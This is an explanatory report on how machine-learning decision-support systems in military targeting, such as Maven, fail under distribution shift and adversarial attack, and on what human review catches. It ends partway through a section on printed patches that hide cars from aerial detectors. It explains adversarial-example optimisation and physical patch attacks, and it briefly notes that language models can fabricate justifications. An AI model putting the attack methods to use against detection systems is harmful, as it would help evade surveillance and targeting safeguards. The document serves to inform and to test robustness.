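# Brittle machine learning in military command and control: how decision-support systems fail, how they are tested, and what human oversight catches

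## Command and control, and the software in its decision chain

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and systems that support it. A headquarters gathers reports from sensors and units, works out what is happening, decides what to do and sends orders. A decision support system is software that informs or recommends a military decision that a human formally makes. The decision chain runs from sensor data through detection, identification, threat evaluation, a proposed action and human approval to execution.

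Much of the software along that path is either a decision tree or a classifier. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests on measured values that ends in a label or an action. For an aircraft, the tests might be whether it is descending, whether it is faster than an airliner, and whether it answers a radio challenge. Experts can write the tests by hand, or an algorithm can derive them from data. A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image or a radar return, to one of a fixed set of labels, with a score. Developers usually build one by machine learning. They collect many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, without anyone writing down what a truck looks like. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support systems to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on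 intricate decision trees, and describes a later shift from hand-made rules towards training on data.

Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those a system was built or trained for. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If its training images all come from Houston, it may not work on images of Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different from above. The paper adds that operators can sometimes see that performance has dropped, but not always.

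### One vehicle, from sensor to strike

Suppose a drone is filming a road with a single truck on it.

Detection takes a video frame, which is a grid of pixel values, and draws a box around the pixels that probably contain an object. Classification takes the pixels inside the box and assigns a label with a score, such as "military truck, 0.87". Many models do both in one pass. Developers fix the list of labels beforehand, so a model with no label for water tankers will give a water tanker some other label. A score of 0.87 means that about 87 out of 100 such labels are right only if the model is well calibrated, and someone has to measure how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is correct.

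Each frame shows only one moment, so tracking software takes successive detections, with their times and positions, and joins those that plausibly belong to the same object into a track. The track is a running record of where the truck has been, how fast it is going and in which direction. If the truck drives under a bridge and a different one comes out, the software may record both as one truck.

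Identification assigns the truck an allegiance, which can be friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. It uses the track, the label and any other evidence, such as positions reported by friendly units, intercepted radio traffic or an intelligence report about the road. For aircraft, the evidence also includes identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer with a code. A finding that the truck is hostile needs evidence beyond the label "military truck", because two armies and a civilian haulier may all drive the same model.

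Threat evaluation ranks each identified track against all the others, based on its identity and the surrounding situation (how far the truck is from friendly troops, where it is heading, what it could be carrying). The next step uses the ranked list and a list of available weapons, with their ranges and ammunition, to propose an action, such as firing on the truck with a certain artillery battery.

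A human then reviews the proposal, with as much of the evidence as the screen shows, and approves it, rejects it or asks for more information. Legal judgement begins earlier. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reconstructs US Army exercises from observation and interviews. In those exercises, soldiers narrow the potential targets to the lawful ones before they prioritise them and assign them to firing units. In the execution step, an approved proposal becomes an order to fire. Analysts afterwards examine the damage and store their assessment.

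The person who approves the proposal may see "hostile military truck, third priority, battery in range". Each part of that description is the output of an earlier step.

### Systems that recommend, systems that a human can veto, systems that act alone

Software in this chain can have different levels of authority. Some systems only recommend an action, and nothing happens unless a person acts on the recommendation. Others fire unless a human vetoes the action, so an operator who is distracted or undecided has in effect consented. A system that acts alone selects and engages its target with no human in a position to intervene.

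A Pentagon directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), so it applies whether or not an operator can veto an engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people routinely use the various terms interchangeably. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that US policy does not require a human in the loop for every engagement, contrary to common belief.

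Automated air defence shows why the distinction depends as much on how a crew uses a system as on the equipment. Aegis is the US Navy's shipboard combat system, and Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that the US military deployed both in the 1980s with expert systems, which follow rules written by specialists and can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators activate that mode. In another mode, the same battery fires only after a human authorises each shot, so a crew can change the degree of autonomy in the middle of a watch. The automatic mode exists because there is little time between detecting a missile and being hit by it.

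Weapons that act alone are not new either. Wood and colleagues list the Israeli Harpy, a munition that attacks radars, among systems that select their own targets within limits people set in advance. They also describe a module from a Ukrainian drone maker that takes over the final approach when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, so the drone's degree of autonomy depends on enemy jamming.

### The Maven Smart System

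The best-documented decision support system in use in 2026 is the US military's Maven Smart System, developed by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon effort to label objects in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. The current system, which an expert quoted in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) calls "essentially an overlay", combines sensor data, satellite imagery, intelligence on enemy troops and the positions of forces into one picture. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson counts more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026).

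The truck example matches how Maven works fairly closely. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes Palantir demonstrations in which computer vision models outline potential targets in yellow, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A component called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes a weapon for each target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that once a human approves, Maven passes the target data and the fire order to the artillery's own control system, so nobody has to retype coordinates. Users can also ask the system questions in ordinary language. As of April 2026, Anthropic's Claude supplied that function, though the Pentagon was looking for a replacement.

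*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Every US combatant command had licences by early 2026, and an agreement of 1 October opened the system to the whole Marine Corps, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Much of this use is unrelated to strikes. Marines file their situation reports through a Maven application, and officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

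The six throughput figures below are not comparable. Three are counts of targets struck in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, and the other three are goals or capacities.

| Figure | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | Army leaders, in Probasco | A goal: decisions to choose or dismiss a target |
| 1,000 an hour | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, in Tom's Hardware | Recommendations the system can generate |
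| 1,000 a day, or 5,000 with language models | Katrina Manson, in GZERO Media | Targets the system can process |
| Over 2,000 in 96 hours | Defense officials, in Terrill | Targets identified and bombed |
| 300 to 500 a day | Center for Strategic and International Studies, in Newsmax | Targets struck, once the campaign had settled |
| 13,000 in 38 days | The Pentagon's AI chief, in Harper | Targets struck with Maven's help |

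The strike figures are roughly consistent. Two thousand targets in 96 hours is 500 a day, and 13,000 in 38 days is about 340 a day. A thousand recommendations an hour, if sustained around the clock, would be 24,000 a day, about seventy times the 38-day average. So if Whitworth's figure is right, the supply of recommendations did not limit the pace of the campaign. None of these figures measures how many targets were correctly identified, and the Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment to Newsmax on Maven's performance in the war.

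### The case for speed

Supporters of such tools most often repeat the claim that 20 people now do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. It comes from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. She wrote that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq. That earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. In a later paper, Probasco and Igor Mikolic-Torreira date the achievement to 2022 and attribute the comparison to an analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

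There is no reason to doubt that the saving was large, but the corps achieved it in a series of exercises, ranging from simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The corps' commander also judged progress by how efficient targeting had become. It is unclear how much of the gain came from machine learning. Probasco describes the older process as manual at every stage, from collecting data to matching munitions and seeking permission, so a good part of the saving may have come from putting everyone on one shared workflow, without any classifier.

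Supporters also argue that software can improve accuracy. Large staffs with slow, careful procedures still make terrible mistakes, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. They describe how planners of air operations keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides that fall out of sync between headquarters, which risks hitting civilians or friendly troops. The full planning cycle takes 72 hours, so a commander who changes priorities may wait three or four days for the strike. A shared, current database ought to reduce clerical errors such as mismatched lists, but it would not correct information that was wrong when entered.

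Despite the headline figure, the corps' own experience was mixed. Its first test of Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that the corps' deputy commander later gave the system a "C". Soldiers also told Probasco's team that an algorithm had performed worse when the weather changed. It still worked, and developers could improve it because they were revising the software alongside the troops in 90-day cycles. This is about as well as brittleness can be handled, and it depended on the soldiers being able to see the drop in performance.

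### How a recommendation shapes the decision

Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, as Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports. This may well be accurate about who holds the authority, but it leaves out several ways in which the software affects what those humans decide.

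The most obvious way software shapes a decision is by selecting what people see. Maven highlights images for analysts to review, so if the detector misses a vehicle, analysts may never see it or have the chance to correct the error. Wording and layout also matter. Wood and colleagues argue that the way a system presents its recommendation can incline people to take it for granted, even when the decision is formally theirs. People may respond differently to a screen that shows "hostile" than to one that shows "hostile, 0.61, one source." Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

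Time also limits what human review can catch. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, one person deciding alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty people sharing the load equally, with no second opinions, would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough to confirm a tank in open desert, but it is very little time to find out who has been living in a building. Manson describes an artillery targeter, at first a sceptic, who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little visibility into why the machine had flagged each target. One man's account cannot show how common this is, but it shows that a person can genuinely approve each target, as the procedure requires, and still add almost no independent check.

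### Why "AI" is too coarse a word

Wood and colleagues argue that people debating military systems should, wherever possible, name the particular system and its use instead of saying "AI", because a criticism of one system often does not apply to another. They compare two products for processing intelligence. A face recognition system raises concerns about false matches and bias related to people's appearance. Software that transcribes and summarises intercepted radio speech largely avoids those problems, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious if its developers trained it on the wrong dialect.

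Software components within a single decision chain can also fail in different ways. An image classifier trained only on summer imagery might label a snow-covered tractor "military truck", with a high score and no reason that anyone could inspect. A written rule that treats every vehicle moving near the front line at night as hostile will flag ambulances every time, but an engineer can find and read the faulty line. A language model that summarises reports about the truck might assign it to a unit that no report mentions. CSET warns that such models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

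Fixing a classifier requires images from the conditions in which troops will use it, while fixing a rule requires its author to account for cases such as ambulances. Language models add another difficulty because their purpose is hard to define. Probasco and colleagues describe early products that vendors demonstrated as all-purpose assistants, able to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to a vehicle. They expect operators to use such a system for untested tasks unless it has clear limits based on what has been tested. Maven contains image classifiers, a recommender that pairs weapons with targets and a language model, so a report that "the AI" chose a wrong target does not show which part failed.

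## How classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs

When a targeting system picks out the wrong object, the image classifier is an obvious place to look for the cause, because it runs near the start of the decision chain. Many of its typical errors come from how it turns pixels into a label.

### From pixels to a probability

A neural network that classifies images passes the pixel values through layers of arithmetic and ends with one number for each label on its list. These raw scores can be any size, positive or negative. A formula called softmax converts them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

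pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the raw score for label i, n is the number of labels, and exp is the exponential function. The exponential makes every result positive and turns a modest lead in raw score into a large lead in probability. Suppose a model with three labels gives an image raw scores of 4.0 for "military truck", 1.5 for "car" and 0.5 for "tank". The exponentials are about 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, so the probabilities are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the screen shows "military truck, 0.90".

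Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the formula divides all the confidence among the listed labels and leaves nothing for "none of these". A combine harvester or a patch of wet road therefore gets whichever label scores highest. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the normal behaviour of an ordinary classifier given a new kind of object, such as a species missing from a set of wildlife photographs.

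Softmax also discards information, since its output depends only on the differences between raw scores. Subtracting 10 from each score in the example gives −6.0, −8.5 and −9.5, but the output is still "military truck, 0.90". Scores that low may be a hint that the image resembles nothing in the training data, but the operator sees only the softmax output.

Classifiers often assign an unfamiliar object to one known class with high confidence rather than splitting their confidence evenly. A toy classifier that separates cars from trucks by length alone shows why. After training, the gap between its truck score and its car score equals the length in metres minus 6. An 8-metre truck has a gap of 2, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.88. A 25-metre railway carriage has a gap of 19, so its probability of being a truck is above 0.99999999. The carriage is far from the boundary on the truck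 side, and softmax gives a higher probability the farther an input is from the boundary. Real networks combine thousands of measurements, but in many of them the scores also keep growing as an input moves away from anything in the training set.

Training makes this overconfidence worse. The usual procedure penalises a model by −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. The penalty keeps shrinking as p approaches 1, so once a model labels nearly all its training images correctly, the easiest way to reduce the penalty further is to widen the gaps between scores. This can make the model overconfident even on familiar images.

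### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. Its three kinds require different fixes.

When inputs change, which the technical literature calls covariate shift, the same objects look different. A tank in snow produces different pixels from one in a summer field, and a new sensor or a higher flight path also changes the image. The enemy may force the change. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia, in which Serbian missiles and anti-aircraft guns forced allied aircraft to fly higher than planned, making targets harder to locate. If a classifier had been trained on footage from the planned height, the vehicles in the new footage would have appeared smaller and from a steeper angle than those in its training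 data.

Label shift, or a change in base rates, occurs when the mix of objects changes but each kind of object looks the same as before. Suppose half the trucks in the training data were military, and the army now uses the model on a road where one truck in twenty is. An image that correctly received a probability of 0.87 in training should now receive about 0.26, because the odds against any truck being military are nineteen times higher. A larger share of the model's alerts will also be false. Engineers can correct for this by multiplying each probability by the new share of that label, dividing by the old share, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. But they need to know the new shares, which in a war are often what the classifier is being used to find out.

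Concept shift, or changed meaning, occurs when the same input calls for a different label. For example, if an army starts to move ammunition in ordinary civilian lorries, the correct label for some of those lorries changes from "civilian" to "military", even though they look the same. Better image training cannot solve this, because the images don't show which lorries carry ammunition. That information has to come from another source, such as an intercepted message, an informant or a record of where the lorry has been.

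### Shortcuts in radar images

A shift does the most damage when a classifier has learned a shortcut, a feature that accompanies a label in the training data but isn't part of the object. The standard military example is a set of radar images called MSTAR, for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) collected it with the US Air Force in the 1990s. The images were made with synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes received along an aircraft's flight path into a picture and works at night and through cloud. Each small image shows one vehicle, such as a tank or an armoured personnel carrier, on open ground.

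The collectors mostly imaged each type of vehicle at its own spot, so a model could partly identify a vehicle from the echoes of the surrounding soil and grass, which radar engineers call clutter. In the usual benchmark, developers train on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees, with the same ground in both. A model that has learned to recognize the ground therefore does well on the test too, and its score doesn't show that it relied on the ground.

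Researchers can test whether the background alone predicts the type of vehicle by cutting the vehicle out of every image and training a classifier on what remains. On MSTAR, such a classifier does much better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common types of vehicle. Researchers can also paste a vehicle onto another vehicle's background and see whether the predicted label matches the vehicle or the background.

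High scores on MSTAR partly reflect recognition of the fields where the vehicles were imaged, which will not help a classifier in combat elsewhere. Removing the background from training images helps, but a crude crop also removes the radar shadow on the ground beside the vehicle, which contains information about the vehicle's shape.

### What the field figures show

The 2021 Defense One report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* contains the best-known figure on brittle targeting software, which came from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. He said an experimental target-recognition program did well in ideal conditions, when its sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the program received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right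 perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

This is one officer's summary, which doesn't give the number of images or define "accurate". The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A 2026 report in Air Force Times describes the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", a broader claim than Simpson made. Even so, the 65-point gap between confidence and accuracy is too wide for loose definitions to explain, and one would expect such a gap from the arithmetic of softmax.

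Two early accuracy figures for Project Maven look contradictory but could both be true. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80% on people, vehicles and types of building, a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that early detections were wrong more than half the time. For example, if footage contains 100 vehicles and the algorithm boxes 80 of them, along with 100 shrubs and shadows, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its detections are wrong.

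Manson's description of the first deployment, in Somalia, fits that reading. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the algorithms picked up everything and that their markings flickered on and off. The software assessed each video frame separately, so an object whose score hovered around the cut-off would be marked in one frame but not the next. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. They started using it again after a specialist began working beside them to tune it. During a live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen.

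*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

*NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) relays the most often quoted figures, which come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60%, and 30% in snow. Air Force Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data, but applies them to objects in general and gives the low figure as below 30%, in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither account gives the soldiers' rate in snow, which hides tanks from people too, so the published figures do not show how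 much of Maven's drop was due to brittleness and how much to harder images. They also omit how often soldiers or Maven mistook something else for a tank.

Accounts from 2025 and 2026 contain fewer numbers and are no more encouraging. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes an attempt to adapt Maven's algorithms from satellite images to drone cameras, using a large dataset on Chinese ships. The adapted software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and officials demonstrated this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025. She concludes that automatic target recognition on these drones has not succeeded, although late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone were also to blame.

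Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He still considers it effective in massive offensives against uncamouflaged targets. Putting a net over a tank is deliberate deception, but it also presents an unfamiliar input to a classifier trained on uncovered vehicles.

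None of these figures comes from a published test that an outsider could repeat, but they cover several theatres and sensors, and all show classifiers doing worse on unfamiliar inputs. Maven's success rate fell by at least half in both before-and-after comparisons, from 70% to 30% and from 60% to 30%.

### Recalibrating the confidence

Calibration is the cheapest repair. To measure it, testers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence and, for each bin, compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

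ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If every answer from the Air Force program had carried a confidence of 0.90, its error would have been 0.65. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero.

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by one number, T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the probability of 0.90 for "military truck" in the earlier example becomes 0.68. The order of the labels stays the same, so the model makes as many mistakes as before, but it gives its top label a lower probability. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled images they kept out of training.

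The weakness of that last step is that a T fitted to held-back images of summer fields may not suit snow. Recalibrating the Air Force program for its new sensor would have needed labelled images from that sensor. With them, the program would have reported a confidence of about 0.25 and still been wrong three times out of four. The lower figure would have been valuable, because an officer who sees 0.25 knows to check for himself, but recalibration would not have made the program better at finding missiles.

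### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A more direct remedy is to have the classifier label a sample as unknown when it contains too much new information to be reliably assigned to a known class. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) groups several research fields with this aim under the name novelty detection.

The simplest detector rejects any image whose top probability is low. It would accept the railway carriage, whose top probability was 0.99999999. Another detector uses the raw scores before softmax discards their overall level, for instance by taking the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. In the three-label example this gives 4.1 for the ordinary image and −5.9 for the one whose scores were all 10 lower, so a cut-off at zero would separate them. The carriage might still pass, because its truck score could be very high. A detector that measures distance from the training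 examples would catch it, since no truck in the training set was close to 25 metres long. This works only if the model's internal measurements reflect what is new about the image. A network that learned to tell trucks from tanks may never have needed the features that distinguish a fuel tanker from a troop carrier.

Every detector needs a cut-off. *NovelCraft* (2022), which introduces a set of test scenes from a Minecraft-like world, holds that the choice must depend on how serious false alarms and misses are in the task at hand. If a system processes 10,000 familiar images a day and wrongly flags 5% of them, analysts receive 500 extra images. At 72 seconds each, reviewing them takes ten hours.

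Software that abstains passes any doubtful case to a person, whether or not the input is familiar. If the penalty is w for a wrong label and r for a human check, the software should answer alone only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − r/w. When the penalty for an error is twenty times that for a check, the cut-off is 0.95. The rule is sound if the probability is calibrated, but calibration is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions. If the Air Force program's confidence stayed near 0.90, a cut-off of 0.80 would have stopped few of its mistakes. The rule also assumes that the person checking is more accurate than the software in unfamiliar conditions. That is likely for tanks in snow, but the public figures don't measure it.

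Novelty detectors also miss some kinds of shift. When base rates change, each image still looks ordinary, and only a count over many images could reveal the difference. A civilian lorry carrying ammunition also looks ordinary, and counting will help only if the army changes how many lorries it uses or where they go.

Commanders can decide when not to use the software, instead of relying on it to abstain. CSET recommends that they set the time, place and context in which their staff may use a decision support system, and prepare their forces to change its settings as conditions change. For example, a commander could order staff to stop using tank detection in snow, whether or not the detector provides a confidence score. Someone must first have measured how the detector performs in snow, however, and such an order does not protect against changes that nobody foresaw.

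### SAIL-ON and changes nobody foresaw

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) studied unforeseen changes from 2019 to 2023. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page, the programme aimed to develop software that acts appropriately in novel situations, such as fluctuating weather, unfamiliar terrain and an adversary's surprise actions.

In such research, developers often know what surprises their system will face because they invent them. To avoid this, according to Holder and colleagues, DARPA put a firewall between ten teams that built agents (programs that perceive and act) and six that evaluated them. It also required every agent to work in several settings, including Monopoly, Angry Birds, image recognition and a military simulation. In each trial, an agent performed its task for a while before the evaluators changed something without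 warning. They measured how soon the agent reported a change, how often it raised a false alarm beforehand, and its performance after the change divided by a conventional program's performance before it.

Chadwick and colleagues describe a scenario from the military setting in which an agent controls a fighter that must destroy an ammunition store near two surface-to-air missile launchers. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles have the range it is used to. When the range increases, the missiles shoot the aircraft down, and the agent, which cannot detect the change, sends more aircraft that are also shot down. The paper offers this as an illustration and does not report a number of runs. For SAIL-ON's agents, the designers planned easy, medium and hard versions of the change, with missile ranges centred on 50, 55 and 60 kilometres respectively. Their scoring gave 1 for destroying the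 store, 0.5 for breaking off the attack and 0 for losing the aircraft.

The programme found that an agent can cope with a change without detecting it. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluation of a Monopoly-playing agent in runs of 100 games against three standard opponents. The evaluators introduced a change during one game and kept it for the rest of the run. Without any change, the agent won 76% of its games. Each cell below shows the percentage of the time the agent detected the change, followed by the percentage of games it won.

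| What changed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 40 / 71 | 47 / 65 | 48 / 29 |
| Attributes of existing things | 90 / 70 | 90 / 94 | 75 / 62 |
| How things were represented | 52 / 75 | 32 / 78 | 32 / 82 |

With hard changes of representation, the agent detected the change less than a third of the time and won more often than before. With hard new classes, it detected the change about half the time and its win rate fell sharply, while the best rival team's agent still won 43%. Monopoly is very different from combat, but Holder and colleagues also conclude from the whole programme that performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it. Some agents kept performing well simply because their method never relied on the detail that had changed. Identifying the type of change did not help much either. One of the four authors works at DARPA, and their article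 gives these lessons without a full set of results, so this is partly the programme's assessment of itself.

More important for target recognition, they also found that a classifier that only labels images gets no feedback on its mistakes, whereas a game-playing agent starts to lose when it makes bad moves. The classifier can keep labeling snow-covered tractors as tanks unless a person supplies the right labels.

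### Retraining in a hurry

The US military supplied those labels in 2022. In February, according to Manson in Bateman and Manson, the algorithms used by a targeting cell supporting Ukraine were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. Staff gathered more satellite footage, pressed Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business for better models, and had algorithms retrained overnight using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Kraus reports that by May the cell was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, up to 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

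That is the best evidence that quick retraining can fix a brittle classifier, but it is incomplete. The counts measure output, not how many of the locations were correct. Bloomberg published the 30% figure for snow two years later, although the measurements may be older than the article. Conditions were also favorable, because American satellites could watch without anyone shooting at them and the enemy had lined up its tanks on a road. A model trained on that column might do worse with a single tank under trees.

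Labelling training images is manageable work if the images exist. *Point, click, destroy* estimates that one algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. At half a minute each, labelling them would take about 83 hours, or a little over four hours for a team of twenty. Getting the images is harder. The Defense One report notes that driverless-car researchers can film more pedestrians, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are scarce. Researchers have used real images to generate synthetic ones with other angles and lighting, but these fill the gaps only to the extent that their makers guessed correctly what the missing views look like.

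A retrained model also needs to be tested again, because improving its performance in snow may worsen it in other conditions. Developers can do part of this by adding artificial snow, blur or sensor noise to test images, and free software can help. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 open-source tools for testing robustness and found that only five had any updates to their main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Tools without recent updates may still work well. However, most of the 28 focus on deliberate attacks, so teams testing for ordinary weather have fewer to choose from.

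## How classifiers fail under deliberate attack

An enemy who knows something about a classifier can search for the change to an image that harms the classifier's performance most, whereas snow and fog alter images in ways unrelated to how the classifier works. The enemy's change may be too faint for a person to see.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. In the usual formulation, the attacker takes an image x with correct label y and looks for the change δ that

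maximises L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Here f is the model, L is its loss (the training penalty, such as −log(p)), and ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss on fixed images, while the attacker leaves the model fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, credit Christian Szegedy and others with first showing that changes invisible to the human eye could make image classifiers give wrong labels with high confidence.

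A linear model can show how this happens. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used one in a 2014 paper that Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, count among the subject's foundations. For an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, such a model might multiply each brightness by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and add the results. It classifies the image as "truck" if the total is above zero and "car" if it is below.

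To make the classifier mistake a truck for a car, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so changing 10,000 pixels lowers it by 1.0. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, each pixel changes by less than three levels.

Suppose a classifier labels an object a truck when its score is above zero, and trucks score 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.25. It labels about 98% of trucks correctly. An attack that lowers their average score by 1, to −0.5, makes it label about 98% of them wrongly. Random changes of the same size to the input mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.01. A classifier can therefore pass a test with ordinary sensor noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

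Many neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. The attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the loss, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats.

### What the attacker must know and reach

To make this calculation, the attacker needs the model's parameters or a good substitute for them. The attacker must also get the altered pixels into the model's input. Other attacks require less knowledge or a different kind of access.

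| Point of attack | What the attacker must reach | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| The object: nets, dummies, printed patterns | The vehicle or the ground around it | For a net or a dummy, roughly what the sensor can see. For an optimised pattern, the model or a close copy, and the camera's likely height and angle |
| The signal: jamming, dazzling, false echoes | A position within range of the sensor, with a transmitter or light source | The sensor's frequency band and, for convincing false echoes, its waveform and timing |
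| The training data | A source that developers collect from, or a contractor who prepares data | Which data the developers are likely to use |
| The data feed | The network or computer that carries images to the model | A way in and, for subtle changes to pixels, the model |

Du and colleagues assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, which they consider realistic when the detector comes from open-source software or when the attacker can get a copy and reverse-engineer it. A drone that lands intact behind enemy lines might supply one. An attacker without a copy can optimise an attack against a different model, but it often doesn't transfer to the target. In earlier studies that Du and colleagues review, attacks on the popular detector YOLOv2 did not transfer well to a competing design, or even to its successor, YOLOv3. Decision trees have a simpler version of the same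 weakness, since an enemy who learns their thresholds can stay just inside them.

An attacker with access to the data feed would have the most control over pixels, but may be unlikely to use that access to alter them. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, point out that an intruder inside a military network could do far more destructive things than slightly change pixel brightness. They make an exception for systems in which one service collects images and another processes them, because an attacker could alter the images in transit. Maven may well have such handovers, since it combines many feeds. An intruder could also insert false text, including contradictory reports for a language model to summarise.

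### Printed patterns filmed from the air

An attacker who paints a truck can't control every pixel of a camera's image, so physical attacks usually use a patch, which covers a limited area but can change it by any amount. Outdoor tests are uncommon. *CBA* (2023), which proposes a new attack of this kind, describes physical attacks on aerial detection as "somewhat scarce" compared with digital ones. Two teams that printed their patterns and filmed them from above got opposite results.

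Du and colleagues, in Adelaide, tried to hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector that they had trained on overhead images. They photographed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They then used the photographs to optimise coloured patterns meant to stop the detector from finding the cars. During optimisation, they resized, rotated and dimmed the patterns at random so that they would still work despite small differences in placement and light, and they penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

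The team printed one design as a sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 metres for the car's roof and another as three strips, each 3.2 metres long, to lay on the ground around the car. They returned to film three of their own cars and measured the detector's objectness score, which is its confidence that a box contains any object. The table shows how much each pattern reduced that score.

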